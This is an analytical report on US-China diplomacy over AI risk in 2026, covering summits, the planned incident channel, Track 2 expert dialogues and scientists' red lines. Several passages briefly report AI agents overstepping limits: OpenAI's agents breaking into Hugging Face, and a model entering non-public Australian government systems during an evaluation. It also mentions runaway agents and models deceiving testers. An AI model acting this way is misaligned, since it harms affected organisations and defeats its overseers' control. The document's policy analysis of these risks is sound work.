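The Chinese government announced the AI dialogue on its own. On May 19 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Bessent confirmed the plan in interviews and ranked the "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the trip, beside trade and investment. The evidence for the May 2026 agreement is therefore a Chinese briefing and remarks by American officials. Given Bessent's ranking, it is odd that the White House summary of the trip left out the AI agreement, even though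 it covered poultry. Possible reasons are that the White House wrote the summary for American workers and farmers, and that Trump himself has doubts about guardrails.

Neither side said much about what the dialogue would cover. Shortly before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said he hoped for a "race to the top" on safety and advised both countries to "check brakes before setting off", the image Ding Xuexiang had used at Davos. Xie's phrase could cover almost any danger, including loss of control, while Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors was fairly specific.

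Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. Meanwhile, specialists disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, hoped for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander thought such agreements were hopeless so early, and recommended that the two sides regularly exchange technical knowledge without bargaining. They also feared a repeat of Geneva. The meeting needed engineers, but according to rumour China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee.

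Reports of a September date for the talks came out on July 21. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that these would be the first AI talks under Trump. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was getting ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai that month. Bessent had told Americans that China was interested because it was behind. Each public thus heard that the other country was entering talks out of weakness, which makes it easier to start talks but harder to make concessions in them.

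### New York, September 20

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, four days before the Washington summit. On AI, Xinhua reported only that the teams had held "dialogues on AI related issues". On September 24, China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, which is true only if one starts counting with the Trump administration. The ministry may have meant the first meeting in the series that the presidents had agreed on in May.

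The leaders of the two delegations in New York were counterparts, both senior economic officials who knew each other from the trade talks. In Geneva in 2024, a White House technology team had met diplomats from a regional department, and the talks suffered because one side lacked authority and the other perhaps lacked focus. The New York delegations had authority, but their leaders were matched as trade negotiators. The ministry announced the AI talks together with the results of the eighth round of trade consultations, and Xinhua named no technical experts. It is not public whether anyone at the talks could explain how an agent escapes from a test environment.

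Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He also announced that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), in the US Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, adds that the two sides aimed for a common view of the main AI risks, such as runaway agents.

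That last detail is a change from May, when Bessent aimed to keep models out of criminals' hands, which would not stop a runaway agent. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, between his two statements. The American agenda now included runaway agents, the kind of failure Xi had named in Shanghai, also in July. The two governments' concerns had moved closer, but Bessent gave no sign of what he would offer to reduce the risk.

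### Washington, September 24

Xi's state visit lasted from September 23 to 25. The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the night of Friday, September 25, and Xinhua published its account a few hours later. Unusually, the two accounts agree almost word for word.

According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House wrote that the countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", its term for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the purpose as "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". Each government also announced the incident channel in a single sentence.

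Officials had evidently worked together on this language and on the general formula for the relationship, which both governments now based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House's May summary had used only "fairness and reciprocity", and Chinese diplomats care about the word "respect". An AI commitment that both governments publish in matching words on the same day is harder to disown than one that a minister mentions on television. In that respect, the September announcement is the firmest result of the talks since Lima.

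The agreement on an AI channel still lacks detail. The governments did not say what counts as an incident or what a notice must contain. They also left unclear which incidents belong to this channel and which to others. Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), a Xinhua list, lists the AI channel separately from a memorandum on military crisis communication that the two armed forces promised to sign as soon as possible. An accident with an autonomous weapon might fall under either. CBS News reported that analysts saw no major breakthroughs at the summit but thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) includes technology competition among the questions the presidents left open.

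The only clear difference between the texts is that the White House reported an agreement to say "super intelligence" and Xinhua did not. Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout, and two months later the Chinese press was still writing *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for it. Perhaps Xi agreed out of politeness and had no intention of introducing the new term at home. The matter is trivial in itself, but it is an example of American officials announcing an agreement that the Chinese side neither published nor acted on.

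### "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

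That same week, Trump's Treasury secretary had proposed a formal channel with China for AI incidents, but Trump had also just attacked international control of AI at the United Nations. Roytburg reasonably concludes that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy are not fully consistent.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if by a guardrail Trump means a rule that tells American companies what they may build. An incident channel would let American laboratories go on as before, and would give their government someone to call in Beijing when something went wrong. The Department of Justice also acts after the harm, so a president who dislikes regulation can accept both the channel and the department's role.

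Bessent's plan of November 10 to exchange methods for testing models before release fits less well, because testing methods are of little use unless companies apply them, and American companies still do so voluntarily. In the same speech he spoke of sharing methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that notifying each other of incidents helps only after a problem has occurred, so the governments should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. He thinks an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle to this.

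Prosecution is also a limited safeguard between countries. American prosecutors can charge an American company or a criminal they can arrest, but they can do very little when someone in a third country misuses a model that a Hangzhou company released.

Despite Trump's claim about China's position, Xi clearly does not want to leave AI exactly where it is at home. Chinese regulators already require a test before a chatbot's public launch, and Xi asked in July for laws and emergency plans. He may have told Trump privately that he wanted no joint rules yet. Chinese negotiators cannot easily judge how far they can rely on an offer from Bessent, because Trump wanted some guardrails in May, then none beyond the courts in September. Around the time of the summit, he told reporters that new guardrails might cause America to lose its lead, according to a November report in The Straits Times.

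### What China wanted from the next round

On October 2, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account of China's state media, set out a Chinese agenda for the November AI dialogue with the United States. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"), cites a person close to the Chinese negotiating team. This person said that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to get to specific problems in the next round.

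The article recommends that the governments agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, because they cannot coordinate on a "major risk" that they define differently. It also recommends that they settle what each must report about an incident, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. Finally, it calls for China to take a full part in the discussion and for more countries to be heard.

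State media would hardly have printed a negotiator's remarks on such a subject without permission, though an article on social media is not a government position. The first item fits Chinese regulators' work at home, where the AI Safety Governance Framework already grades risks. The second is surprisingly demanding, because someone on the Chinese side was asking for deadlines and consequences, and Chinese officials are usually the ones who prefer general principles. The third is about China's standing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had written in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into American frameworks for assessing risk, and a Chinese official might suspect that Bessent's offer to share best practices meant exactly that.

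Both lists include incidents. Bessent also wanted to discuss testing methods, and the Chinese side wanted to start with definitions. A round of talks could sensibly have covered all three, because comparing test results requires a definition of what the tests are meant to detect.

### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the mood as warm, with hand-holding and a short hug. The two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

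The two presidents again gave different impressions of what they wanted on AI. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). He has never explained which guardrails would not count as regulation. An incident channel would be a guardrail of that kind, so he may have meant only what the countries had already announced in September.

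According to the Chinese account, China and the United States should ensure that AI stays "always under human control". Caixin made this its headline. Xi had used the same phrase in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September. The word "should" expresses Xi's view and does not show that Trump accepted it.

After returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. If he is right, the 2024 understanding, which covered a single decision about nuclear weapons, now extends to military decisions in general.

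His wording changed during the interview. He spoke first of "any military decisions that SI makes", then of AI acting on its own in "major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander ordered an attack and sent drones that pick their own targets, the first version would require a human to be involved in each choice of target, while the last would require only the commander's order. A military that was automating most of its weapons could therefore comply with the last version without changing anything.

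Voice of America pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contains the claim. It may still be true, since Bessent had travelled to China for the meeting and leaders do reach understandings that they prefer not to write down. A rule about humans in military decisions would also follow from Xi's own phrase, since "always" should include military use. But in September the two governments had shown that they could publish matching sentences within hours when both wanted to, and the "super intelligence" episode had shown that American officials sometimes announce more agreement than the Chinese side will formally endorse.

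I suspect Xi said something general about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent reported what he took it to mean for the military. American planners should not rely on his account until a Chinese official repeats it in public. Bessent insisted that competition between the countries would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

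### The texts side by side

The table shows the two governments' published wording side by side. Where a government published nothing on a point, the table gives officials' spoken remarks.

| Date | American text | Chinese text | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | "Candid and constructive"; concern about misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive"; objection to American restrictions | No, separate summaries |
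| November 2024, Lima | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Xi affirmed the same point | No, a political declaration |
| May 2026, Beijing | No mention of AI in the summary; Bessent confirmed talks in interviews | The presidents agreed to launch a dialogue between governments | No |
| September 20, 2026, New York | Spoken only: Bessent proposed notices of AI incidents | The teams held "dialogues on AI related issues" | No, a proposal |
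| September 2026, Washington: dialogue | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" | No |
| September 2026, Washington: next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next round to be held in November" | No |
| September 2026, Washington: incidents | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" | No, and no published procedure |
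| September 2026, Washington: terms | Both countries will say "super intelligence" | No mention; the text uses "artificial intelligence" | No |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Spoken only: "joint guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | No |

As the last column shows, none of these commitments is binding, but binding ones would not necessarily have been worth more. Neither government could take the other to court over them, and the Lima statement has lasted two years without legal force. A commitment would be more valuable if it were precise enough for each side to tell whether the other had kept it. Only the nuclear statement and the incident channel come close to that. A country either has or has not told the other about an accident, but without a definition of "incident", it can always claim that the accident did not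 qualify.

The texts also give some evidence about whether China's concern is real. The Chinese government was the first to announce the dialogue officially, when the White House did not mention it, and someone on the Chinese side asked for reporting deadlines. But an insincere government could easily have done both. Neither government has yet told the other anything that embarrasses itself, although American companies were responsible for the year's two best-known incidents.

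### The round due in November

The November round may not have taken place. On November 24, five days after the presidents met, Caixin still described the next dialogue as "set for November" and reported no result. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials on AI, an agreed list of risks or a procedure for the incident channel.

The September texts differ slightly, and the difference affects whether the deadline was met. Xinhua promised a "round", which suggests delegations and an agenda. The White House promised an "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times took at the time to mean the presidents' own meeting. Bessent had also said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A conversation between Trump and Xi that touched on AI could therefore have met the deadline under the American wording, but it is difficult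 to see how it did under the Chinese wording, given the specific problems the negotiator had wanted to settle.

Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, since both delegations were there and governments sometimes keep technical talks private. Or they may have run out of time again. The presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they already have to decide on tariff cuts and the trade truce. If officials do not define an incident before then, the two governments will still have promised to call each other without agreeing when to do so.

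## What experts from both countries have agreed outside government

By the autumn of 2026 the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents but had not defined what counts as one. Scholars, scientists and retired officials from both countries have been working on such problems since 2019. They have produced glossaries, accident scenarios, red lines and research agendas. In these documents they agree on far more than their governments do, but none of it binds either country.

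### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented channel links Tsinghua CISS with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, led the first rounds. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes day-long meetings in Beijing and Munich, and then online. By June 2026 the two institutions had held 14 rounds.

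Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, explained their logic in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. If each country thinks the other does not understand how military AI can fail, each expects the other to skip safeguards and is tempted to do the same. Early in the talks, each team therefore sent the other a memo on how it thought such systems fail. The memos showed that both sides knew the dangers, which removed one excuse for skipping safeguards.

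The teams also played through simulated crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, without saying whose system it was. When the teams met in person, Chinese and American players sat on the same side. She found that they could discuss even the use of nuclear weapons this way, and that each country's players revealed their worries through the scenarios they proposed.

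The dialogue's main publication is a glossary, which began to appear in 2024. It sets each government's published definition of a term beside the other's without merging them. The first terms included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Bessent's three versions of what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen differed on just such a question of definition, namely what a human must do for a decision to count as human.

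In January 2025 the teams still disagreed about artificial general intelligence. Ryan Hass of Brookings found his Chinese colleagues more doubtful that it would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS attributed the gap partly to a Chinese tradition that treats intelligence as endless learning from experience. By September 2026 Chinese regulators were writing about AI that improves itself, so the doubts may have come more from the state of the technology at the time than from philosophy.

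A second series of talks focuses on weapons accidents. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes one exercise in which a faulty algorithm makes a weapon from "Green-Land" kill a pilot from another invented country. The participants soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident, so they worked on standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. The aim was for one country to be able to trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed.

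Participants in private talks also say things that joint statements leave out. An American participant recalled that someone on the Chinese side, possibly joking, proposed a "75% safety level" for a weapon and asked whether the cost was one dead American.

### Whether the experts prepared the nuclear statement

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue suggest that it helped bring about the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said at the 2025 webinar that the experts had agreed on the principle and that Biden and Xi then endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, went further and traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

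*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings commentary from spring 2024, is the best evidence of what the experts agreed. It reports that the American and Chinese teams already believed humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The commentary came out before the Geneva talks and months before the Lima summit, so the claim was not made in hindsight.

The experts agreed first, but that does not show they changed anyone's mind, and the American government needed little persuading. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the Biden administration had put its own prohibition in a national security memo a month before Lima. China's change is the one that needs explaining, since NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never made the statement before. But experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden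 launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) already saw signs in November 2023 that Beijing was open to the idea.

The public testimony about the dialogue's influence comes mostly from people who took part in it or funded it. When the webinar's host asked Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, whether the talks had met her hopes, she spoke of mutual understanding and the glossary but did not mention Lima, and she called the progress "to some degree limited". In February 2024, nine months before the Lima statement, her colleague Sun Chenghao and a co-author made a broader claim on the website China-US Focus, writing that unofficial dialogues had laid an important foundation for official ones.

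Others credit officials. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration pushed hard to get AI safety onto the presidents' agenda, and that Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder" but later saw little downside. Concordia AI's newsletter credited the Geneva meeting, but accounts from people familiar with the meeting make it seem an unlikely source of agreement. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Hass called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

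The experts may still have helped modestly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They would probably find the same idea less suspicious if a former vice foreign minister had already spent years discussing it. An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that retired officials brief their old colleagues "over a beer" until those colleagues feel safe recommending a subject to their leaders. He was explaining how AI reached the agenda of the 2023 San Francisco summit, and he too was describing his own influence. The dialogue probably made the nuclear sentence easier for Beijing to accept, but only someone on the Chinese side could confirm that.

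### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists more than security specialists. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua founded the series in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories wanted no AI system to:

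- copy or improve itself without human approval
- seek power or influence it should not have
- help people build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- deceive its developers or regulators about any of these abilities

These red lines are much more specific than Xi's "always under human control" and predate his keynote by more than two years. But the signatories had no power to enforce them, and OpenAI's agents arguably crossed the fourth when they broke into Hugging Face.

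The group has issued a statement after each of its five meetings. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) names the signatories of the first statement, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the latest. The table lists only the Chinese participants whose involvement is on record.

| Meeting | Main points | Chinese participants include |
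|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety | Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi signed |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The five red lines | Yao signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | Developers should prove to their own governments that a system will not cross the lines; countries should prepare for emergencies | Yao signed; Xue Lan of Tsinghua took part |
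| Shanghai, July 2025 | Misaligned AI and the need for international cooperation | Yao took part |
| London, 2026 | States should act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang signed |

In London the group shifted its focus from loss of control over AI to misuse by criminals and terrorists. The signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and mentioned loss of control as a later challenge. This focus on misuse is close to what Bessent wanted to discuss in May. Sheehan had found people in China sceptical about the threat of terrorists using AI, but two of the country's most senior computer scientists evidently take this kind of misuse seriously.

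*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, says that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and that the officials were enthusiastic. Enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence of commitment. However, the later Shanghai framework on which DeepSeek's release policy draws covers much the same dangers as the scientists' list. The scientists may have influenced Chinese companies through this framework, although American laboratories were drawing up similar lists and could have supplied the same ideas.

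### Chinese names on two international reports

China was one of more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated someone to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* published in February 2026. The report also lists Yao and Zhang among its senior advisers and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its writers. None of them signed it as they would a declaration. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the governments that nominated its members did not endorse the contents. The companies that reviewed the text included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but no Chinese companies.

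Chinese companies had a larger part in a document from Singapore that July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) proposes which problems researchers should tackle first. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The other contributors include employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, and two people from CAICT. All of them took part as individuals.

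Nobody on the list is from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. Nobody is from the American government either, although officials from Britain, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea contributed.

Because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, the contributors wanted developers to retrain a model for harm themselves before releasing it, to see what a criminal could do with it. They considered careful filtering of the training data the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Moonshot tried that kind of filtering three months later. An Alibaba employee's name on the list does not bind Alibaba, but it suggests that people inside the company know the argument against its practice.

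Yao and Zhang had a role in IDAIS, the safety report and the Singapore document, and Concordia AI's staff helped write the last two, so the three are not independent signs of Chinese concern. Together they show that a small circle of prominent Chinese specialists has been worried for some time. They provide little evidence of what engineers at most Chinese laboratories think. Those engineers gave Graylin the impression that loss of control ranks low among their concerns.

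The group does have a way to influence Chinese rule-making. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that Zhou leads a working group, formed a few months earlier, on technical standards for AI safety. Zhou can therefore agree on a research priority in Singapore and help turn it into a Chinese standard, though no American participant in these talks could promise to do the same in the United States.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

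*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement in what each country tells its own people, rather than in meetings between the two. It compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024.

They took the government documents from a digital policy database and a Concordia AI survey of Chinese AI safety, and added company white papers and the technical papers that accompany new models. Most dated from 2023 or later. They left out local rules, think-tank reports and international declarations, because they wanted to know what each side says at home. They made an exception for two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars.

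Researchers who knew both languages read the texts line by line and marked 430 passages by the risk or the type of rule they discussed. Two authors then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, and discussed where their grades differed. They called an overlap strong if nearly all the passages agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence suggested that the countries understood the subject differently.

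| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users cannot see how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
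| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The overlap is strongest on the topics that matter least for catastrophic risk. Any government would say that AI should be reliable and that experts should be heard. The researchers did not compare either country with a third, such as Brazil or France, so the strong grades may only reflect language that every country uses.

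Chinese and American discussions of dangerous capabilities use similar words for different concerns. American officials asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do. CAICT's testers put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography, so they mainly checked what the model would write. In 2024 TC260's drafters mentioned AI-made chemical or biological weapons in a standard, then removed the passage from a later draft. Self-replication and escape from human oversight appeared in some Chinese texts but far more often in American ones.

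Both sides proposed outside audits, but for different purposes. The Americans wanted them because an independent tester might catch what the developer missed, while the Chinese texts mostly presented them as an option for companies that lacked the staff to test their own models.

The comparison is also dated. Much of the American material came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese material predates all three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, including the 2026 edition, which describes models deceiving their testers. A new comparison might well find China closer to the American position of 2024 than the American government is now. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that documents may not show how officials carry out a policy, and that talks would not necessarily do the most good on topics where the two countries agree. Siddiqui also works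 for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so the study comes from people who hope for dialogue. Anyone can check its grades against the documents, however.

### Telling a personal view from an approved one

A Chinese professor who calls for cooperation may be giving her own opinion, repeating the government's, or testing an idea on its behalf. A reader can often tell which by comparing her words with official statements.

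The unsigned introduction to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), published by Tsinghua CISS in June 2026, calls on the two AI powers to work together so that AI better serves "the progress of human civilization". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had said almost exactly the same thing on May 19, including that phrase, China Daily reported (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The introduction therefore repeats the ministry's position and is not further evidence that Chinese experts agree with it.

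By contrast, Sun writes in his signed essay in the same publication that both countries should consider the possible benefits of using AI in nuclear command systems. A spokesman would probably avoid saying this because it is awkward alongside a presidential promise of human control, so it is more likely to be Sun's own view. He could publish it at a leading Beijing university, which suggests that the authorities allow debate on the subject.

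Timing is weaker evidence. Xiao, Sun, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University and a large Beijing think tank all published pieces favouring talks with the United States within four days in May, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Officials may have encouraged them, but editors also want articles on a summit in the week it happens. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a Chinese scholar who thinks the talks are a mistake may keep quiet once Xi has approved them.

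An approved message is a better guide than a scholar's opinion to what Chinese negotiators will say, though it is a poor guide to what Chinese specialists privately fear. The American participants in the Thailand talks assume that someone at every meeting is there to collect information on them. One told DefenseScoop that he doesn't mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence reaches the government faster.

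R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks for seven years, told Hass that such talks let governments explore an idea with "total deniability". Either government can suggest an offer through a professor and drop it if the other reacts badly. An American negotiator who hears a promising idea this way can ask He Lifeng's team to repeat it in official talks.

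## Which joint measures could work

Officials and experts from the two countries have put forward seven main kinds of joint measure on AI, from a line for reporting accidents to inspected limits on how companies train their models. The governments trust each other too little to take compliance on faith, so a useful measure has to survive that distrust. Four tests help to sort the proposals:

1. Does a country gain from the measure even if the other one cheats?
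2. Does taking part leak capability, that is, teach a rival how to build stronger models or better weapons?
3. Can each country check that the other is complying?
4. Does each government have an agency that could run the measure?

A country has less need to check on its rival if it gains from a measure whatever the rival does. Sheehan (2026) builds on that idea in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each government reduces the dangers at home because its own security requires it, and the two share what they learn. He thinks strong, binding agreements are probably impossible for now.

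Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that talks between the two countries fail not only because of distrust, the usual explanation, but also because the people who know how to test frontier models are not the officials with power over them. The best American testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot license a model or stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. China's CAC can keep a chatbot off the market but was not set up to judge frontier risks. CnAISDA, the Chinese association, does no testing itself, although several of its members do. The Asia Society argues that presidents who announce cooperation will get "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies that can set thresholds and follow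 up.

Its main example is the 2024 Geneva meeting, which had no second round. Trump's lack of interest in such talks explains the absence of a second round at least as well. But CAISI, which began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, has survived under Trump. An office with staff and a technical job seems harder to abandon than a series of meetings.

### The incident channel

The channel that Trump and Xi announced in September is the measure closest to working. Bessent wants either government to be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government has said publicly what counts as serious, who would staff the channel, or what either should do after an alert. Neither has announced a deadline for replying.

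*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, defines an incident as a single event that endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The danger must arise because an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and attacks that a state has clearly ordered.

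That definition may be too narrow. According to EconoTimes, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed patient records. The incident did not require a large-scale response, so it would not count. But if the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials who found the intrusion might well have suspected American intelligence. A trigger designed to prevent misunderstandings should probably include any unauthorised entry into another government's systems, whether or not it does damage.

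China and the United States could also agree to notify each other when AI warning signs reach a set level. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes six warning levels, numbered from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 includes isolated cases in real use, and level 3 a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that a system is strategically hiding what it does. At level 5, attempts to regain control fail. The governments could require notification from level 4 upwards, but they would first have to adapt the scale to rate the severity of single events, because it tracks the state of the whole field.

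Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department provide the American staff, with technical help from CAISI, and that the foreign ministry provide the Chinese staff, with help from the CAC. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts. For the Chinese side, their alternative of putting the CAC in the lead looks better. According to the Asia Society, the foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the agencies that manage AI. The CAC answers to a party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a post, so a warning that reaches the CAC could reach Xi quickly.

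### What earlier hotlines teach

Before Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, the Soviet embassy sent urgent messages by telegraph runner. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the ambassador's recollection that his staff could only pray the runner would not stop to chat with a girl. The Cuban missile crisis had just shown how dangerous such delays were. In 1971 the two governments agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and about planned missile launches.

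The United States and China opened a line between their capitals in 1998 and another between their militaries in 2008. Ruhl gives one case in which a call seems to have helped. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly assured his counterpart that none was coming. The failures are better known:

- In 1999 American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and calls on the hotline went unanswered.
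- In 2001 American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan island, and again nobody in Beijing picked up.
- In 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which left the defence line practically useless.
- In 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States.

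The closest parallel to an AI accident is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States had done serious harm by mistake and wanted to explain itself to China, which suspected intent. The new channel exists for this kind of situation, but the line between the two governments failed in 1999.

Nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days, according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The equipment was not at fault. Even when both sides want to use the defence line, a call requires 48 hours' notice.

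Written notices would work better than a telephone line, because officials in Beijing need permission to speak, while a duty officer can receive a notice without replying. Washington and Moscow have had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers since 1987, which exchange written messages in fixed formats around the clock. Chinese leaders could also authorise duty officers in advance to confirm receipt.

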